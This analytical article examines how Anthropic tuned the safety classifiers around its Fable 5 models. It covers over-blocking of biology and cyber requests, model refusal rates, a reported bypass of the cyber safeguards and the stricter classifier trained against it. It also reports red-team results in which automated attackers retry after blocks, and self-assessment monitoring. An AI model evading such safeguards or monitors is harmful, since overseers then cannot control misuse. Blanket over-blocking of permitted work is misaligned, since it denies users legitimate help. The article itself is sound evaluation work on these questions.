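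A developer can widen a safety margin by lowering the threshold or by writing broader rules and labelling the training data to match. A lower threshold is easy to reverse. Training on the broader labels, however, makes the classifier treat harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as harmful, so narrowing the margin later requires new training data. Anthropic appears to have used broad rules for biology, because it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and later retrained the classifier to let more through.

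Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two main reasons for this choice. The first is that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic, and legitimate and dangerous research can look alike. For example, producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The second is that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

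This is a reasonable argument for starting broad, particularly when blocked users still get an answer from another capable model. It does less to justify the exact size of the margin, because the company had published no estimate of how much additional harm the outermost part prevented. High-school biology and pathogen research carry very different risks, even though both are biology.

### How users reacted

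Soon after launch, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of triggered filters were spreading online and that the filters seemed "quite sensitive". It described the filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated position on risk.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Scores on such tests partly reflect the classifier and Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5 alone.

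Developers also complained about the interventions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that they were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

The chat model's own refusals probably contributed little to these complaints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, includes a test of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, run without the production classifiers. Fable 5 refused 0.59% of the prompts with Claude.ai's standard instructions and 0.01% without them. The prompts cover 16 policy areas, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the classifiers' block rate in biology or coding.

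### A stricter classifier after a bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, following a report that outside researchers had found a way around its cyber safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The company trained a new classifier aimed at the reported technique before the model returned on July 1.

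According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement doesn't give the size of the increase. It also doesn't describe the new training data, so we can't tell whether Anthropic added harmless examples that resemble the attack.

Li and Liu measured a similar trade-off when they added attacks to a detector's training data. The Fable 5 case is less informative because Anthropic may also have changed the threshold. The 99% figure measures recall on only one known technique.

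The fix gave programmers more false positives but, by Anthropic's account, brought little security benefit. The company says the bypass reached only low-risk behaviour inside the safety margin, and that less capable models could do the same things. The government may have judged the danger differently, and Anthropic had a practical interest in getting its model back into use.

### New rules for biology

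On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85% across its products.

Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives while still barring dual-use work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The new rules allow questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and more of the clinical work that doctors and nurses do. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Claude Opus 5.

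The 85% gives a rough idea of how broad the first classifier was. Suppose it caused 100 fallbacks and the new one causes 15 on the same requests. If the new classifier still catches everything the new rules forbid, at most 15 of the original 100 requests were forbidden. The first classifier would have stopped at least five or six permitted requests for every forbidden one. If the new classifier misses some forbidden requests, the first one was more precise than this suggests.

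That calculation also depends on what Anthropic counted. The August post describes 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, reports that the same update made the classifier fire 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is accurate, the figure doesn't cover advanced research, and total fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85%.

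Among changes to deployed classifiers, this update comes closest to the experiment suggested by the 2025 chemistry results, which was to add rules for a neglected harmless subject and retrain. The large drop in false positives suggests that the earlier rules, and the training data generated from them, were a major cause. It doesn't prove this, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the threshold or the underlying model also changed.

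Anthropic says the drop is partly due to the classifier now recognising subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions. Anthropic's diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end, so that more of the safety margin is permitted. Much of the improvement must have come from this move, since the first classifier deliberately blocked most biology.

The post says only one thing about misses, which is that the company checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't give miss rates from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any.

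### Did the cyber classifier improve, or did the policy change?

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. The announcement reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes this partly to a new policy that lets the model search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders. The policy still blocks writing exploits and searching compiled programs, where attackers without the source code have more to gain.

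A policy change affects both the number of false positives and the classifier's behaviour. The invented numbers below show how often two classifiers intervene in the same sessions. In this example, the old policy forbids searching source code for flaws, and the new one allows it.

| Kind of request | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits (forbidden under both policies) | 40 | 40 |
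| Searching source code for flaws (newly allowed) | 30 | 5 |
| Routine coding (always allowed) | 30 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 64 |

False positives fall by 60%, from 60 to 24, when counted under the new policy, and by 37%, from 30 to 19, when counted under the old one. Total interventions fall by 36%. A company could truthfully report any of these percentages, but only the 37% figure is limited to requests that were always allowed.

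In the same announcement, Anthropic also describes the change as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. False positives and total interventions can both fall by 60% only if nearly all interventions were false positives, or if correct interventions fell by a similar share. The two passages may describe the same measurement in different words. Axios reported more cautiously that some users could see a 60% reduction.

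The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The announcement compares the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the classifier from late June, which had become stricter after the bypass, part of the improvement may only reverse the earlier increase in false positives. The system card predicts significantly fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but gives no percentage.

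The system card has better evidence of an improvement in the classifier itself. Anthropic took cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out sessions that were purely defensive, such as writing secure code or responding to an incident. The July policy already listed these tasks as benign, so blocks on them were mistakes under both policies. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5 did. According to the card, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the new model is more capable.

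Even here, the policy change may have helped. A programmer must find and understand a flaw before fixing it, so a classifier that has to block searches for flaws will easily confuse fixing with searching. Once searching is allowed, the requests that are still forbidden look less like ordinary coding, and the classifier can learn to tell them apart more easily. According to the card, the revised policy made this reduction possible.

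### What Anthropic published about misses

The Fable 5.1 system card reports the cyber classifiers' recall on harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories. The classifiers "fully saturate" this test, meaning they caught practically everything in it. This rules out a large loss of recall on those examples, but a saturated test can't show whether a later version becomes slightly worse or better.

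Attack tests are more demanding. In one, an automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times per task, see when the classifier blocks it, and go back to try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Both policies forbid the tasks in this test, such as deploying ransomware.

Together with the result on defensive coding, this is fairly good evidence that the classifier got better at telling allowed content from forbidden content. It blocks less of the content that was always allowed, with no clear loss of protection against forbidden content. Raising the threshold alone would probably have made the attacks easier. Results at a fixed false positive rate would make the comparison more convincing.

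Three outside organisations also tested the safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and obtained something useful on two of the dual-use ones.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

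These tests cover the whole system, including the chat model's own refusals, so they don't measure the classifier's miss rate. They also don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, although 10a Labs reported that "refusal behavior was consistently restrictive in cyber tasks".

According to the card, Anthropic started the harmful part of the training data with a set of harmful exchanges, varied them to imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most, and repeatedly added attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible. The passage doesn't mention harmless examples. If long agent sessions were mostly harmful in the training data, the classifier could learn to treat length or tool use as a sign of an attack, which would cause false positives for people who use Claude Code.

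### When the text can't settle the question

Some false positives will remain however good the training data is. A criminal and a security tester working under contract can send the same request for an exploit. A classifier that sees only the text must either block both, which is a false positive for the tester, or allow both, which lets the criminal through.

Anthropic instead vets users, offering the same underlying model with looser safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos, to organisations that pass a review. The base rate of attacks is far lower among vetted users, so the same text is less likely to be part of an attack and a classifier can let more through. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic has kept this division. The general version still has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and the company has expanded both verification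 programmes.

Vetting reduces false positives only for users who are granted access. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. The general classifier would still screen equally harmless questions from a student or an independent researcher elsewhere.

### How mistakes get back into the training data

In the biology update, Anthropic describes turning corrections of a deployed classifier's mistakes into new rules, then generating training examples from those rules. OpenAI's 2022 pipeline instead trained directly on labelled production text. Generating examples from written rules keeps users' messages out of the training set, but the new data covers only the harmless uses that someone thought to write down.

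A company also has to see its classifier's mistakes to learn from them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, in part to find and reduce false positives. It ruled out using this data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety. The launch announcement does not specify whether Anthropic may train safety classifiers on it.

By September, customers had objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic announced a system in which companies store the data on their own cloud servers and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects confidential material such as patient records, but Anthropic will probably see fewer false positives from hospitals, banks and other businesses unless they report them. The next round of training data could then under-represent their harmless requests.

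Deployment also changes what users ask. If biologists stop asking Fable about biology because it keeps switching to another model, the flag rate falls even though the classifier is no better. The flag rate can also rise after the classifier improves, because people return with harder questions. A fair comparison requires running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests, as appears to have been done in the test of defensive coding.

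Users notice false positives, especially when they see a notice that a classifier intervened. Only the occasional researcher reports a miss. Retraining a classifier only on user complaints would therefore make it steadily more permissive, while retraining it only on reported bypasses would make it steadily stricter, as happened in June.

Finding the harmful requests a classifier misses requires a separate search. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system asks Claude whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. Anthropic uses these assessments for monitoring and still relies on separate classifiers to block requests, so a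 false positive in an assessment mainly wastes a reviewer's time.

At a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority. The researchers report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped improve the company's other classifiers. Because the reference labels come from another model, the 78% measures agreement between the two models. The test therefore doesn't count harm that both models overlook as a miss, and it counts a harmless conversation as a success if both flag it.
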